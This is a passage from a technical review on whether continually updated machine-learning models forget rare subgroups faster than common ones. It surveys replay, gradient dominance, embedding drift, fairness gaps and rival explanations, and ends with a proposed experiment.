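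The squared length measures how much the battery reports' own examples reduce their loss, and multiplying it by p leaves almost nothing. The dot product measures the effect of all the other messages. If the two gradients are equally long, the loss on battery reports falls only when the cosine of the angle between them is above −p/(1−p). The angle can therefore reach 104 degrees for a subgroup with a 20% share, but only 90.06 degrees for one with a 0.1% share. At the smaller share, almost any conflict with the other messages outweighs the subgroup's own examples.

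In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022) derived the same kind of condition for classes of unequal size. They showed that gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce the loss for every class, even when the loss has a simple bowl shape, the easiest to optimise. In one of their experiments, one class had 60 times as many examples as the other. The network at first learned only the common class, and its accuracy on the rare one was zero. In *Imbalanced Continual Learning with Partitioning Reservoir Sampling*, Kim, Jeong and Kim (2020) call the underlying problem gradient dominance.

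Francazi and colleagues found that rescaling the gradients so that every class influences the update equally prevents the initial drop when each step uses the whole dataset, but not when it uses small batches. A small batch contains so few examples of a rare class that even the direction of that class's gradient is unreliable. This problem is severe in online updates. About 37% of batches of 1,000 messages contain no battery report. If a batch contained only one and the engineers multiplied its gradient by a thousand, that report's accidental features would count as much as all the other messages together.

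When a network is trained from scratch, gradients from common cases dominate only temporarily. Once the network fits those cases, their gradients shrink and it starts to learn the rare ones. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports this sequence, with accuracy on the rare class falling to 0% before it recovers. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026), a network learning to recognise four handwritten digits, two of them rare, began to improve on the rare ones only after about 100 steps. When rare examples were given more weight in the loss, the losses on rare and common digits fell together.

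A deployed classifier has already been through this phase. While the inbox stays much the same, common messages produce small gradients and should do little harm. A new product or returns policy makes their gradients large again, and the classifier may get worse at rare messages as it fits the change. If changes come quickly, the next may arrive before performance on rare messages has recovered. The constant c in the resting-level model is at best an average over quiet and busy periods.

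### Proportional replay copies the imbalance

Replay should help because it puts old cases back into training, but reservoir sampling, the usual way to fill the memory, gives rare cases no larger a share than they had in the stream. The n-th message to arrive enters a memory of size m with probability m/n and replaces a stored message chosen at random, so every message seen so far has the same chance of being in the memory. Kim and colleagues point out that this strength becomes a weakness when the stream is imbalanced, because the memory is equally imbalanced.

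A memory of 2,000 messages holds about two from a subgroup with a 0.1% share, such as battery reports, and there is a 14% chance that it holds none. If it holds two and each training step replays 32 stored messages, one of the same two reports turns up about once in 31 steps. In the resting-level model, such a memory doesn't help battery reports. They make up 0.1% of both the stream and the memory, so they make up 0.1% of any mixture, and the resting level stays at 0.17. A memory of the launch data, with its 2% of battery reports, would raise the resting level to 0.68 if it supplied half of all training examples. Proportional replay does help with a subgroup that has vanished from recent messages, because the memory covers the whole past.

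Kim and colleagues propose dividing the memory according to a compromise between proportional and equal shares. If $n_i$ is the number of examples of class i so far, the class gets the fraction

$$p_i = \frac{n_i^{\rho}}{\sum_j n_j^{\rho}}$$

With ρ = 1, the memory holds classes in the same proportions as the stream, and with ρ = 0, every class gets the same space. Suppose 100,000 messages have arrived, 100 of them battery reports and the rest spread evenly over nine other labels. Of the memory's 2,000 places, battery reports get 2 with ρ = 1 and 21 with ρ = 0.5. With ρ = 0 they would get 200, which is twice as many as have arrived. The model also learns less from replaying a few reports repeatedly than it would from new ones, so the benefit grows more slowly than the reports' share of the memory.

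Some evidence suggests that a replay set's coverage matters as well as its size. Wang and colleagues compared two replay sets of about equal size, one with a single biography of every person and the other with two biographies of half the people. The model forgot noticeably less with the first. *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (2019) used handwritten digits, with 2,000 examples for one task and 200 for each of the others. Reservoir sampling led to very low accuracy on the small tasks, and selection methods that made no assumption about the stream's distribution improved results by up to 15%.

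Dividing the memory by class requires a count for each class. The support company can count messages labelled as battery reports, but it can count the Portuguese ones only if someone records each message's language. A memory balanced by label can still hold almost no examples from a rare subgroup within a label.

### Fewer features in common with new data

A common subgroup also benefits from messages outside it. Complaints about late, lost and damaged parcels use much the same words, so training on one kind tends to maintain the features used to recognise the others. According to *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), language models retain common knowledge because it recurs and similar text reinforces it, whereas later batches of dissimilar text overwrite rare facts. The paper's method therefore stores specific knowledge in separate parameters that training updates much less often,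 in one set-up once per 4,096 training sequences.

However, having little in common with new data also protects a subgroup, as in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with random place identifiers. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) uses a linear model to show how both effects can occur. A classifier learns one half of a dataset perfectly and then trains only on the other half. Each group of examples has its own features, and the rare group is so small that the second half contains none of it. Training on the second half then has no systematic effect on a rare example's score and only adds a little random noise to it with every step.

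After a moderate amount of training, the noise is too small to change the model's answer for the rare example. With endless training, the weights converge to a solution that depends only on the second half, and that answer becomes random. Mislabelled examples are forgotten much sooner, because they share features with many later examples that have a different label. In this theory, rare cases are lost because nothing maintains them, and the loss is slow. A rare subgroup that resembles a common one but needs a different label would be at greater risk.

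Experiments do not consistently show that networks forget rare cases faster. Maini and colleagues tested this with photographs from subgroups of 32 to 500 images, split evenly between the two halves of the training data. The network learned the small subgroups later, but how soon it forgot an image correlated very little with the size of its subgroup. This is evidence against a simple link between rarity and forgetting, although the test tracked images the network had trained on, not new images from the same subgroups. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) found that the images a network forgot most often during ordinary training tended to be atypical of their class. The network forgot mislabeled images most often, so frequent forgetting alone does not show that a case is rare.

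Language models show a similarly mixed pattern. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), the best predictor of whether a model acquired or retained updated facts about an entity was how often that entity had appeared in the original training data. The model repeatedly gained and lost facts about frequent entities, but it barely learned facts about rare ones, so it had little about them to forget. *LMEnt* (2025) also found that a model can forget facts that appear often in training. It compared versions of a language model saved 20,000 training steps apart. Between versions, the model lost 5.2% of the facts that appeared more than 1,000 times in that stretch of training and learned 8% of those that appeared one to ten times.

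### Long-tailed training and continual learning

Research on long-tailed recognition asks how to train on data dominated by a few classes and still do well on every class. Molahasani, Greenspan and Etemad (2023), in *A Theoretical Bridge Between Long-Tailed Recognition and Continual Learning*, connect this problem formally with catastrophic forgetting. Let IF, the imbalance factor, be the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. Their theorem states that a model trained on all the data ends up close to one trained on the common classes alone:

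$$\lVert \theta^* - \theta^*_H \rVert = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{IF}}\right)$$

Here θ* is the solution for all the data and θ*_H is the solution for the common classes (the head). Rare classes contribute roughly 1/IF of the total loss, so at the best overall solution, fitting them can add only about that much to the loss on the common classes. Near a minimum, loss grows with the square of the distance, so an increase of 1/IF allows a distance of about 1/√IF between the two solutions. Raising IF from 100 to 10,000 shrinks the bound tenfold.

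The proof for deep networks needs extra assumptions about the loss near its minima. In experiments, the distance did grow in proportion to 1/√IF, both for a linear classifier on handwritten digits and for an 18-layer network on photographs. A straight line explained at least 97% of the variation in each case.

The theorem suggests that training an online-updated model to convergence on an imbalanced stream would bring its weights close to a solution that ignores rare cases, even if the launch version did well on them. A few steps per night may never get that far. The theorem also limits the distance between weights, not the difference in accuracy, and a small change in the right weights can greatly affect accuracy on a rare class.

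Molahasani and colleagues use the connection in the opposite direction. They train on the common classes first, then on the rare ones, and use standard methods against forgetting to protect the common classes. With CLIP, a pretrained model of images and text, and an imbalance factor of 100, this gave 79.2% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers from every class. Fine-tuning on all the classes together gave 73.4%, and training in sequence without protection gave 48.0%. The unprotected model forgets the common classes here, because they are missing from the later data. The formal link equates the goals of the two problems but, as the paper states, not the course of training. It therefore does not prove that an online-updated model forgets rare cases first.

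### Tokens that the new text never uses

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, identify a more specific mechanism in language models, which harms tokens precisely because they are absent from the new data. A language model has a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary, called the token's output embedding. To predict the next token, the model combines its representation of the context, h, with each row to produce a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. If token t has probability $q_t$ and y is the correct token, the gradient for the row of t is

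$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = \left(q_t - \mathbf{1}[t=y]\right) h$$

The term in bold is 1 when t is the correct token and 0 otherwise. Training moves the correct token's row towards h and pushes every other row away from h, in proportion to that token's probability. A token that never occurs in the new text is never correct, so training only pushes its row away. Each push is tiny because the token's probability is tiny, but the pushes are mostly in the same direction.

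With plain gradient descent, tiny gradients would cause tiny changes. Most language models, however, train with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Adam keeps a running average m of a weight's gradients and a running average v of their squares, and changes the weight by about

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

If the gradient is always the same number, m equals that number and √v equals its size, so the ratio is close to 1 or −1. The weight then moves by nearly the full learning rate η, however small the gradient is. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero and the weight hardly moves. The default value of the constant ε, 0.00000001, is usually too small to prevent full-sized steps for tiny gradients.

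#### The freezing experiments

To find out how much this drift matters, Han and colleagues trained six language models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 40 million tokens of Korean text, without replay. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English text and computer code. Then they repeated the training with one group of weights frozen at its original values and calculated how much less the model forgot.

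Freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients removed 31.3% to 51.0% of the forgetting in five of the six models, and they learned Korean as well as they did without the freeze. Freezing the corresponding input embeddings, which represent tokens the model reads, made almost no difference. Freezing an equal number of weights in the rest of the network removed 0.4% to 12.3% of the forgetting. The sixth and smallest model collapsed at the learning rate chosen for it, but at a lower rate, freezing the output-embedding weights removed 68.8% of its forgetting.

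The researchers froze one group of weights at a time while the others adapted, so these percentages can add up to more than 100. They do show that a large part of the loss required changes to these particular weights.

#### Vocabulary deficiency

Han and colleagues also propose estimating the risk before training by counting tokens. Their measure, vocabulary deficiency, is the share of positions in a test set of old text whose correct token occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new text. Within each of three models, higher deficiency was associated with more forgetting, measured in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of loss.

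| New text | Deficiency, Pythia models | Forgetting, Pythia-410M | Forgetting, Pythia-1.4B | Deficiency, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Forgetting, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33.9% | 0.043 | 0.056 | 50.6% | 0.026 |
| Code | 55.9% | 0.080 | 0.083 | 52.5% | 0.181 |
| Korean | 63.2% | 0.657 | 0.512 | 61.3% | 0.626 |

The comparison covers only three kinds of text per model, and it is not quite fair because the Korean runs used higher learning rates. For Pythia-410M, the higher rate roughly quadrupled forgetting, though even a quarter of the Korean figure of 0.657 is about twice the figure for code. The measure also failed to predict forgetting across different models. Its rank correlation with forgetting over ten configurations was 0.60, below the threshold of 0.7 the researchers had set in advance. The measure may help a team decide which of two datasets is riskier for a given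 model, but not how much that model will forget.

#### Changing the optimiser

The proposed remedy raises ε from 0.00000001 to 0.0001 for the output embeddings only. For a weight with a steady gradient of 0.00000005, a typical size for these rows, the step shrinks from 83% of the learning rate to 0.05%. Weights with larger gradients, including those for tokens that do occur in the new text, can still move.

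Across seven stable settings, with models of up to 12 billion parameters, raising ε reduced forgetting by 39.4% to 67.9%, in most cases with no loss of new learning. It worked less reliably on Pythia-410M, where in two of six runs it did little to reduce forgetting and the model learned less Korean. Freezing the rows of all tokens that occurred fewer than 1,000 times worked about as well as raising ε, which supports the explanation that drift in these rows causes the damage. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, combining the higher ε with 1% replay reduced forgetting by 79.8%.

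The change has to be in place during training. When Han and colleagues removed the shared direction of drift afterwards, they recovered less than 5% of the loss. The edit by Palit and colleagues restored much of OLMo's recall, but it changed every weight matrix, not just the output rows. Han and colleagues suggest that other weight changes had compensated for the drift during training, so removing the drift alone left the model no better off.

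Teams that fine-tune with LoRA usually avoid this drift by default because they leave the output embeddings frozen. When Han and colleagues trained those weights too, forgetting in Qwen2.5-0.5B rose 23-fold, from 0.121 to 2.820 nats. Raising ε removed 91% of it.

#### When the new text resembles the old

The effect is much weaker when the new text uses the same vocabulary as the old. Han and colleagues fine-tuned three models on Alpaca, a set of English instructions, and on KoAlpaca, a Korean counterpart. Raising ε for the output embeddings reduced forgetting by 29.8% to 43.3% with the Korean instructions but by only 5.6% to 14.6% with the English ones. With English, most of the forgetting came from weights inside the network. Raising ε for those weights reduced forgetting by about a third in the two models they tested this on, but one of them then learned less of the new material.

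This mechanism may not explain much of the forgetting in ordinary online updates, which resemble the English case because tonight's customer messages use nearly the same words as last month's. Even battery reports are not rare by the paper's standard of fewer than 1,000 occurrences in 40 million tokens, or one in 40,000. Each battery report also pulls the label's row back and produces a large gradient, which makes Adam take smaller steps on that row for a while.

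The tokens in these experiments were also scarce only in the new text. Many are common English words that Korean writing does not use, and the experiments measured the average loss on old text, not the loss on its rare subgroups. The closest parallel for the support classifier is a label that disappears from the stream, such as one for a seasonal product, while nightly training with Adam continues. The label's output row would then get only pushes until the next season's messages arrived.

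## Do experiments show that rare cases are forgotten more, and is rarity the cause?

Gradient dominance and proportional replay both suggest that a model will forget rare cases more than common ones. This happens in most experiments that compare common and rare classes. But researchers have also found uneven forgetting when every group had the same number of training examples, so rarity can't be the only cause.

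### An imbalanced stream of photographs

Kim and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2020, in the paper that proposed dividing a replay memory more evenly among classes. They built COCOseq, a stream of 35,072 training photographs showing 70 kinds of object, from a public collection of everyday photographs. The stream has four tasks, each with its own kinds of object, and one photograph can show several objects. They took a pretrained image network and trained it on the stream once, in batches of ten, to name every object in each photograph.

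The researchers called classes with more than 900 training examples majority classes, those with fewer than 200 minority classes, and the rest moderate classes. The test set contained 100 photographs of each class, so rare classes were scored on as many photographs as common ones. They scored each class by F1, which combines the share of the model's detections that are correct with the share of objects it finds. They measured forgetting as the drop from the best past score, scaled so that 100% means total loss.

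| Training method | Majority classes | Moderate classes | Minority classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| EWC | 24% | 35% | 56% |
| Ordinary replay | 15% | 33% | 56% |
| Balanced replay | 22% | 27% | 26% |

Ordinary replay filled a memory of 2,000 photographs by reservoir sampling. Balanced replay used a memory of the same size but divided it almost equally among the classes. EWC (elastic weight consolidation) stores no photographs and instead penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Minority classes were forgotten most under EWC too, so an imbalanced memory can't be the only cause.

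Comparing ordinary with balanced replay is the closest this experiment comes to a causal test, because the stream, network and memory size stayed the same. Giving minority classes more of the memory halved their forgetting, though the majority classes did somewhat worse. But minority classes still lost 47% with ExStream, an older method that also gives classes equal space in memory. ExStream merges similar examples to save space, and Kim and colleagues suspect that the merged examples represented their classes poorly.

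Fine-tuning alone shows no difference between the bands because the model completely forgot the old classes in all of them. Each new task contained none of the old classes, common or rare, so nothing slowed the loss. In this experiment, a gap between common and rare classes appeared only when some method preserved part of the old performance. A support classifier that still trains on a few battery reports each week is closer to the replay conditions.

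#### How much was there to forget?

The minority classes also started from low scores. After training with ordinary replay, average F1 was 67.0 for majority classes, 47.8 for moderate ones and 14.5 for minority ones. Another model, trained on all the classes mixed together and so with no earlier task to forget, scored 72.9, 53.2 and 12.7. The replay model did slightly better than this one on minority classes, so its poor final score on them is mostly a failure to learn them well.

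Low starting scores also make relative losses look larger. The final scores and the percentages in the table imply best past scores of very roughly 79, 71 and 33. The absolute falls would then be about 12, 23 and 18 points, and the moderate classes would have lost most. This calculation is crude because the final scores include the last task's classes, which the model had no time to forget, but it shows that the ranking of the bands may depend on the measure used. Kim and colleagues warn against comparing methods by their forgetting scores, because a model that performs badly throughout has little to forget.

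F1 also depends on a threshold, the score above which the model reports an object. If new training lowers all the scores for "toaster", F1 for toasters can fall to zero even though photographs with toasters still score higher than those without. Mean average precision depends only on this ranking. By that measure, ordinary replay lost 9% on majority classes, 16% on moderate ones and 23% on minority ones. The order is the same as for F1, but the gap is narrower, which suggests that part of the loss in F1 was recoverable.

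Results were less consistent on a second stream, NUS-WIDEseq, which has 49 classes in six tasks of very unequal size. With ordinary replay, the differences in F1 were even larger, with losses of 34% for majority classes, 68% for moderate ones and 97% for minority ones. With EWC, however, moderate and minority classes had similar F1 losses, 65% and 63%. EWC's losses in mean average precision were all small, and were larger for majority classes (7.8%) than for minority ones (4.8%).

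### Later work on long-tailed streams

Many later methods start from large pretrained models and store no old examples. In *PANDA*, Raghavan, He and Zhu (2025) tested 14 of them on two versions of the CIFAR-100 photographs. One version had the same number of photographs in every class. In the other, the most common class had about 100 times as many as the rarest. The models learned the classes in ten tasks, and the test set was balanced in both cases.

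Average forgetting was higher on the long-tailed version for ten of the 14 methods and lower for the other four. The mean increase across all 14 was only about half a percentage point. Accuracy fell for every method, by 6.3 points on average. So most of the harm from imbalance seems to have come from the models learning less rather than forgetting more.

The comparison has two weaknesses as a test of rarity. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training photographs per class, so making some classes rare means discarding photographs, which leaves the long-tailed version smaller as well as less balanced. The forgetting scores are also averages over all classes, so they can rise either because the model forgot more of the rare classes or because it had learned weaker features and forgot a little of every class.

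The paper's proposed remedy gives more direct evidence. It cuts the most recognisable patches out of photographs of rare classes, pastes them into photographs of common classes and labels the results as the rare class, until rare and common classes are about equally frequent within a task. This reduced average forgetting for all 14 methods, by 0.1 to 2.9 points. As with balanced replay, making rare classes more frequent helped, but the pasted photographs also show rare objects against new backgrounds, so the benefit may come partly from variety. O'Neill and colleagues found that variety in the later training greatly affected what a language model retained.

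More imbalance did not always mean more forgetting. Raghavan and colleagues also added a separate skew within a single task, which they regard as a harder test. They tried this with four of the methods and three choices of task, and average forgetting was lower in all 12 combinations than with the overall imbalance alone.

### Languages other than English

A language model's rare cases include questions in languages that make up little of its training text. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models of up to 80 billion parameters further on legal or medical material, and compared each model's results on 28 existing benchmarks before and after. They counted any harmful drift as forgetting, and some of the largest changes were in default behaviors such as the length and formatting of answers.

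Among the capability tests, multilingual performance fell most. Fine-tuning on 60,000 instructions and answers, half of them legal, lowered it by as much as 29.4% in the Llama family. Training instead on pairs of better and worse answers lowered it by about 9%. The Gemma models barely changed. After legal training, the largest Qwen model lost 16.4% on the multilingual tests, while its score on a general-knowledge test rose by 0.4%.

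This fits the idea that models forget rare cases more, but the data don't measure rarity. The multilingual score combines school mathematics in ten languages with reading questions in six. Swahili and Telugu are scarce on the web, but the tests also include German, Spanish and Chinese, which are common there. If a model had scored equally well in ten languages, a 30% fall could mean that it had lost three of them completely or become somewhat worse at all ten.

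To test whether rarity is the cause, researchers would need each language's score and its share of both the original and the new training text. They would also need more questions. Thede and colleagues sampled 500 from each of the two multilingual benchmarks to keep the cost down. If the languages have equal shares, the mathematics sample has about 50 questions per language. That is enough for a pooled score but too few to compare Swahili with German reliably.

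Their other experiments don't show a simple rule for how the new data affects forgetting either. About half of the fine-tuning examples were general ones, which they included as replay. Removing these examples increased forgetting of some abilities and reduced it for others. Replacing the legal data with a general collection had similarly mixed effects. General examples may protect an ability only if they exercise it.

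### Equal numbers, unequal losses

If rarity in the training data fully explained forgetting, a model should forget groups with equal numbers of examples about equally. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 7B on a safety task and then on an unrelated task. In one safety task, ToxiGenQA, the model judges whether a statement about one of 13 demographic groups is toxic. In the other, BBQ, it answers questions that can elicit stereotyped answers, in nine categories such as age and religion.

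The researchers sampled the same number of examples from each group, about 170 per group for ToxiGenQA and 250 per category for BBQ. The second task contained no safety examples, so every group was equally absent from it. They trained for 100 steps on each task and repeated every experiment three times. To measure unevenness they defined biased forgetting, the loss for a group minus the loss for the whole safety task:

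$$\text{BiasedForgetting}_{A,g} = \text{Forgetting}_{A,g} - \text{Forgetting}_{A}$$

Here A is the first task and g is the group. Forgetting is accuracy just after training on A minus accuracy after training on the second task. If accuracy falls by 20 points overall and by 27 points on statements about one group, biased forgetting for that group is 7 points.

Every pair of tasks showed some biased forgetting. It was largest, at 10.09 points, when the model was trained on ToxiGenQA and then on CommonsenseQA 2, a set of yes-or-no questions. Overall accuracy on ToxiGenQA fell by 38 points in that case, so the worst-affected group lost about 48.

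Part of that difference could be chance. ToxiGenQA has 4,455 test statements, or about 340 for each of the 13 groups if they are similar in size. After a loss of this size, each group's figure would have a standard error of roughly 2.7 points, and the largest chance error among the 13 groups would typically be about 4.5 points. The ten-point difference is clearly larger than that, but the true difference is probably smaller than the reported one.

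The pattern across experiments is harder to attribute to chance. Statements about Muslims had the greatest loss after each of the three second tasks, and those about Jewish and Native American people were repeatedly among the worst affected. The ranking of the 13 groups after science questions had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the ranking after one set of common-sense questions and 0.46 with the ranking after the other, so the same groups tended to lose most whichever second task was used. However, the experiments used the same test statements, so a few borderline statements could have shifted a group's result in the same direction each time.

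The groups appeared in equal numbers in both rounds of fine-tuning, so Ung and colleagues can rule out unequal frequency there as the cause. But Llama 2 had already trained on a vast amount of web text, in which some of these groups appear far more often than others, and they can't rule out that earlier imbalance.

#### Similar formats and larger losses

The overall drops in accuracy on the two safety tasks suggest another cause. The table shows these drops, in percentage points, after training on each of three different second tasks.

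| Safety task | After ARC (science) | After CommonsenseQA | After CommonsenseQA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGenQA | 6.9 | 4.0 | 38.1 |
| BBQ | 43.5 | 46.9 | 13.5 |

ARC, CommonsenseQA and BBQ all ask the model to choose a lettered option and to answer in the same words. ToxiGenQA and CommonsenseQA 2 both have only two possible answers. The losses were three to twelve times larger when the two tasks had similar formats. One would expect this pattern if interference depends on resemblance, as it did for Kaplan and colleagues' invented places. But the comparison covers only six pairs, which also differ in other ways, and Ung and colleagues mention similarity only as one possible influence.

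#### Curvature

Ung and colleagues looked instead to curvature to explain why the model forgot safety tasks more than others. Near a minimum of the first task's loss, curvature determines the damage. If further training changes the weights by Δθ, then

$$\Delta L_A \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H_A\, \Delta\theta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2$$

where λ_max is the curvature in the steepest direction.

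The researchers estimated λ_max from 50 training examples per task. It was much higher for ToxiGenQA and BBQ than for the three question-answering tasks, and differences in curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in later forgetting, a close fit but to only six tasks. They measured curvature for whole tasks, not for groups, so their results can't explain why performance fell more on statements about one group than on those about another. Computing λ_max separately on each group's examples would be a natural next step.

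In a third round of training, as little as 5% of the safety data, or just over 100 examples, nearly restored the original accuracy. Much of the lost performance was therefore probably hidden rather than erased. It would be useful to know whether accuracy recovered equally for every group.

### Opposed gradients

Training can harm one group and spare another even if both are equally common. *Fair Class-Incremental Learning using Sample Weighting* (Park, Kim and Whang, 2024) illustrates this with three classes of points on a plane. Class 0 is centred at (−2, −2), class 1 at (2, 4) and class 2 at (4, 2). The model learns classes 0 and 1 together, then trains on class 2 while replaying a few stored points from the first two. As the model learns class 2, its accuracy drops sharply on class 1 and stays the same on class 0.

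Class 2 lies close to class 1 and far from class 0. Its average gradient was 127 degrees from class 1's, so the two conflicted, and 88 degrees from class 0's, which is almost perpendicular. The first-order formula therefore predicts that the loss will rise for class 1 and change very little for class 0.

Park and colleagues turn this into a condition for a widening gap. Suppose the model already does better on group 1 than on group 2, so that group 1 has the lower loss. Write g₁ and g₂ for their average gradients and g_new for the gradient of the new data. To first order, the gap widens whenever

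$$g_1 \cdot g_{\text{new}} > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad g_2 \cdot g_{\text{new}} < 0$$

Training then lowers the loss of the group that was ahead and raises the loss of the group that was behind. The condition doesn't include either group's size. Rarity may still matter indirectly, because a rare group often starts behind and has little influence on g_new.

Park and colleagues found that the first-order formula's error was large at the start of a new task and small later. This is a limitation, because much of the damage may occur in those first steps. Park and colleagues also cite earlier work on CLAD, a method whose developers traced uneven forgetting between classes to conflicts in how the network represents them.

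### Demographic groups in deepfake detection

Das, Böse and colleagues (2026), in *Time to Fake It*, tracked uneven losses over a longer and more realistic series of updates. They trained an image network to tell real faces from fake ones on 11 datasets, in the order of their public release. Each dataset contained fakes made with a different method or group of methods. The researchers trained the network only on the labels "real" and "fake", and used annotations of age, gender and skin tone to test it after each round.

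One of their measures of the gap between groups is 0 when accuracy is the same for every group and approaches 1 as the groups' accuracies diverge. After training on the first dataset alone, the gap on that dataset was 0.07 by skin tone, 0.06 by age and nearly 0 by gender. The table shows the gaps on the same dataset after all 11 rounds, along with average accuracy over all the datasets.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Gap by skin tone | Gap by age | Gap by gender |
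|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on all data so far | about 99% | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| SOYO | about 93% | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| DER++ | about 88% | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| GradMatch | about 88% | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

DER++ and GradMatch replay stored images. SOYO learns a separate set of prompts (small trainable additions to the network's input) for each dataset and processes each new image with the set that seems to fit it best. SOYO retained the most accuracy of the three but had by far the largest gap by skin tone, larger even than the 0.41 gap with plain fine-tuning.

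The same mismatch appeared between datasets. With DER++, accuracy on the third dataset fell by only about six points, but its accuracy gap between age groups grew more than any other dataset's. Das and colleagues conclude that changes in fairness did not follow overall forgetting. A team that chose its update method by average accuracy would have picked SOYO without learning about its effect on fairness across skin tones.

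Retraining on all the data so far serves as a control. Groups that were scarce in the stream were also scarce in the accumulated data, but the gaps stayed as small as they were at the start or shrank. So scarcity alone did not create the gaps in this experiment. They appeared when the model trained on one dataset after another.

#### Did scarce groups get less protection?

The researchers then tested whether the methods protected scarce groups less. Replay did, because each group's share of GradMatch's memory followed its share of the data. For SOYO, they counted how often it sent an image to the prompts for that image's own dataset. Children were as scarce as older people, yet their images reached the right prompts as often as those of adults. Images of people with the darkest skin tones did so less than 50% of the time, compared with 50% to 60% for the lightest, although the darkest tones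 made up more of the data.

EWC protects weights according to their importance for a whole dataset, so a group that relies on different weights gets less protection. Das and colleagues measured how closely each group's important weights matched those of its dataset. Women with dark skin made up about 12% of the training data, yet their important weights matched the dataset's better than those of women with medium skin, who made up about 34%. Light-skinned men and women were also scarce, and their important weights matched poorly. Scarcity therefore explained some of the differences but not others.

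These measures capture protection and don't directly show how much accuracy each group lost. Some of the ten skin tones are rare in the test images, so a few unusual faces could enlarge an accuracy gap. The researchers repeated the training with five random seeds, which shows how much the results vary between training runs but not how much they depend on which faces are in the test set.

### Rival explanations

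Rare subgroups tend to differ from common ones in ways other than frequency. Rarity causes some of these differences and is only correlated with others.

Rarity also leads to weak initial learning. A model usually learns a class with 50 training examples less well than one with 5,000. On COCOseq, even the model trained on all the data together scored only 12.7 on minority classes. When starting scores are this low, which classes seem to lose most can depend on the measure.

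**Small margins** result from weak learning, and they can make the same interference cause more errors on rare cases than on common ones. Suppose the margins of two subgroups both have a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 2 for the common subgroup and 1 for the rare one. If updates lower every margin by 0.5, errors rise from 2.3% to 6.7% on the common subgroup and from 15.9% to 30.9% on the rare one. The same disturbance therefore reduces accuracy by 4.4 points in the common subgroup and 15.0 in the rare one. None of the experiments above reports margins by frequency, so it's unclear how much of the observed difference arises this way.

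If rarity is harmful because it leaves small margins, it is still a cause of forgetting, but rarity at launch matters more than rarity in the updates. Rarity at launch and rarity in the updates need different remedies. Extra launch examples would widen the margins and delay the losses, but they would not stop the decline if the updates still contained too few examples, as in the resting-level model.

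**Similarity to new cases** has the best support as an independent cause. It explains Park and colleagues' results with clouds of points without any difference in frequency, and it is consistent with the large losses between tasks with similar formats. Similarity and rarity don't always occur together, and similarity can protect a subgroup if the similar cases have the same label. But companies often create a rare label for a special case of something common, such as a battery fault among ordinary product complaints. Such labels would have more similar cases with different labels than most, which would put them at greater risk of being forgotten.

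**Poor labels** could also make rare subgroups look fragile. Annotators have less practice with unusual cases, and Maini and colleagues found that networks forget mislabelled training examples especially quickly. Wrong labels in the test set have the opposite effect. If a fraction e of the labels in a two-class test are wrong at random, a true loss of D appears as

$$D_{\text{measured}} = (1-2e)\,D$$

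Poor labels could exaggerate the forgetting of a rare subgroup or conceal part of it. For example, if one label in ten is wrong, a true loss of 20 points looks like 16. Ung and colleagues used a version of the toxicity data that excluded statements where annotators disagreed about which group was targeted. The losses were still uneven, but the toxicity labels may have been worse for some groups.

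**Small test sets** can produce large apparent losses by chance, especially when forgetting is measured as the fall from the best past score. Suppose true accuracy on a subgroup stays at 70% through ten versions, and each version is tested on 20 fresh cases. The best of the ten scores will typically be about 86%, so the next version will typically seem to have lost about 16 points. With 2,000 cases per version, the false loss is under two points. Using the same cases every time reduces the problem, because successive versions make many of the same mistakes. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the differences in COCOseq, which has equal test sets, but it remains a concern for the small groups in the deepfake data.

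On this evidence, rarity probably contributes to forgetting. The best evidence is that minority classes were forgotten less when they had a larger share of the replay memory. But rarity is a poor guide to which group will be forgotten most. Among groups of the same size, what the new data resemble could matter more, and some common groups may be at greater risk than rare ones.

### An experiment that varies frequency alone

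To isolate the effect of frequency, researchers would have to assign it to subgroups at random. They could start with 40 subgroups that have plenty of labelled cases, such as complaints about 40 different products. The launch model would train on 200 examples from each, so that no subgroup would start out less well learned because it had fewer examples. A reference set with 500 cases from each subgroup would give each subgroup's score a standard error of about two points.

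They would then randomly divide the subgroups into four sets of ten and create a stream of 100,000 messages. Each subgroup would contribute 2,000 messages in the first set, 200 in the second, 20 in the third and none in the fourth. Ordinary messages about other matters would fill the rest of the stream. The number of steps, the learning rate and the order of the common messages would stay fixed.

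The researchers would repeat the experiment three more times from the same launch model, rotating the sets so that every subgroup had each frequency once. Complaints about toasters, for example, would be common in one run, scarce in two and absent in the fourth. Their labels, test cases and resemblance to the ordinary messages would stay the same, so any consistent difference between the four results for toasters would come from frequency. The subgroups could still affect one another, but random assignment would keep this from favouring any one frequency.

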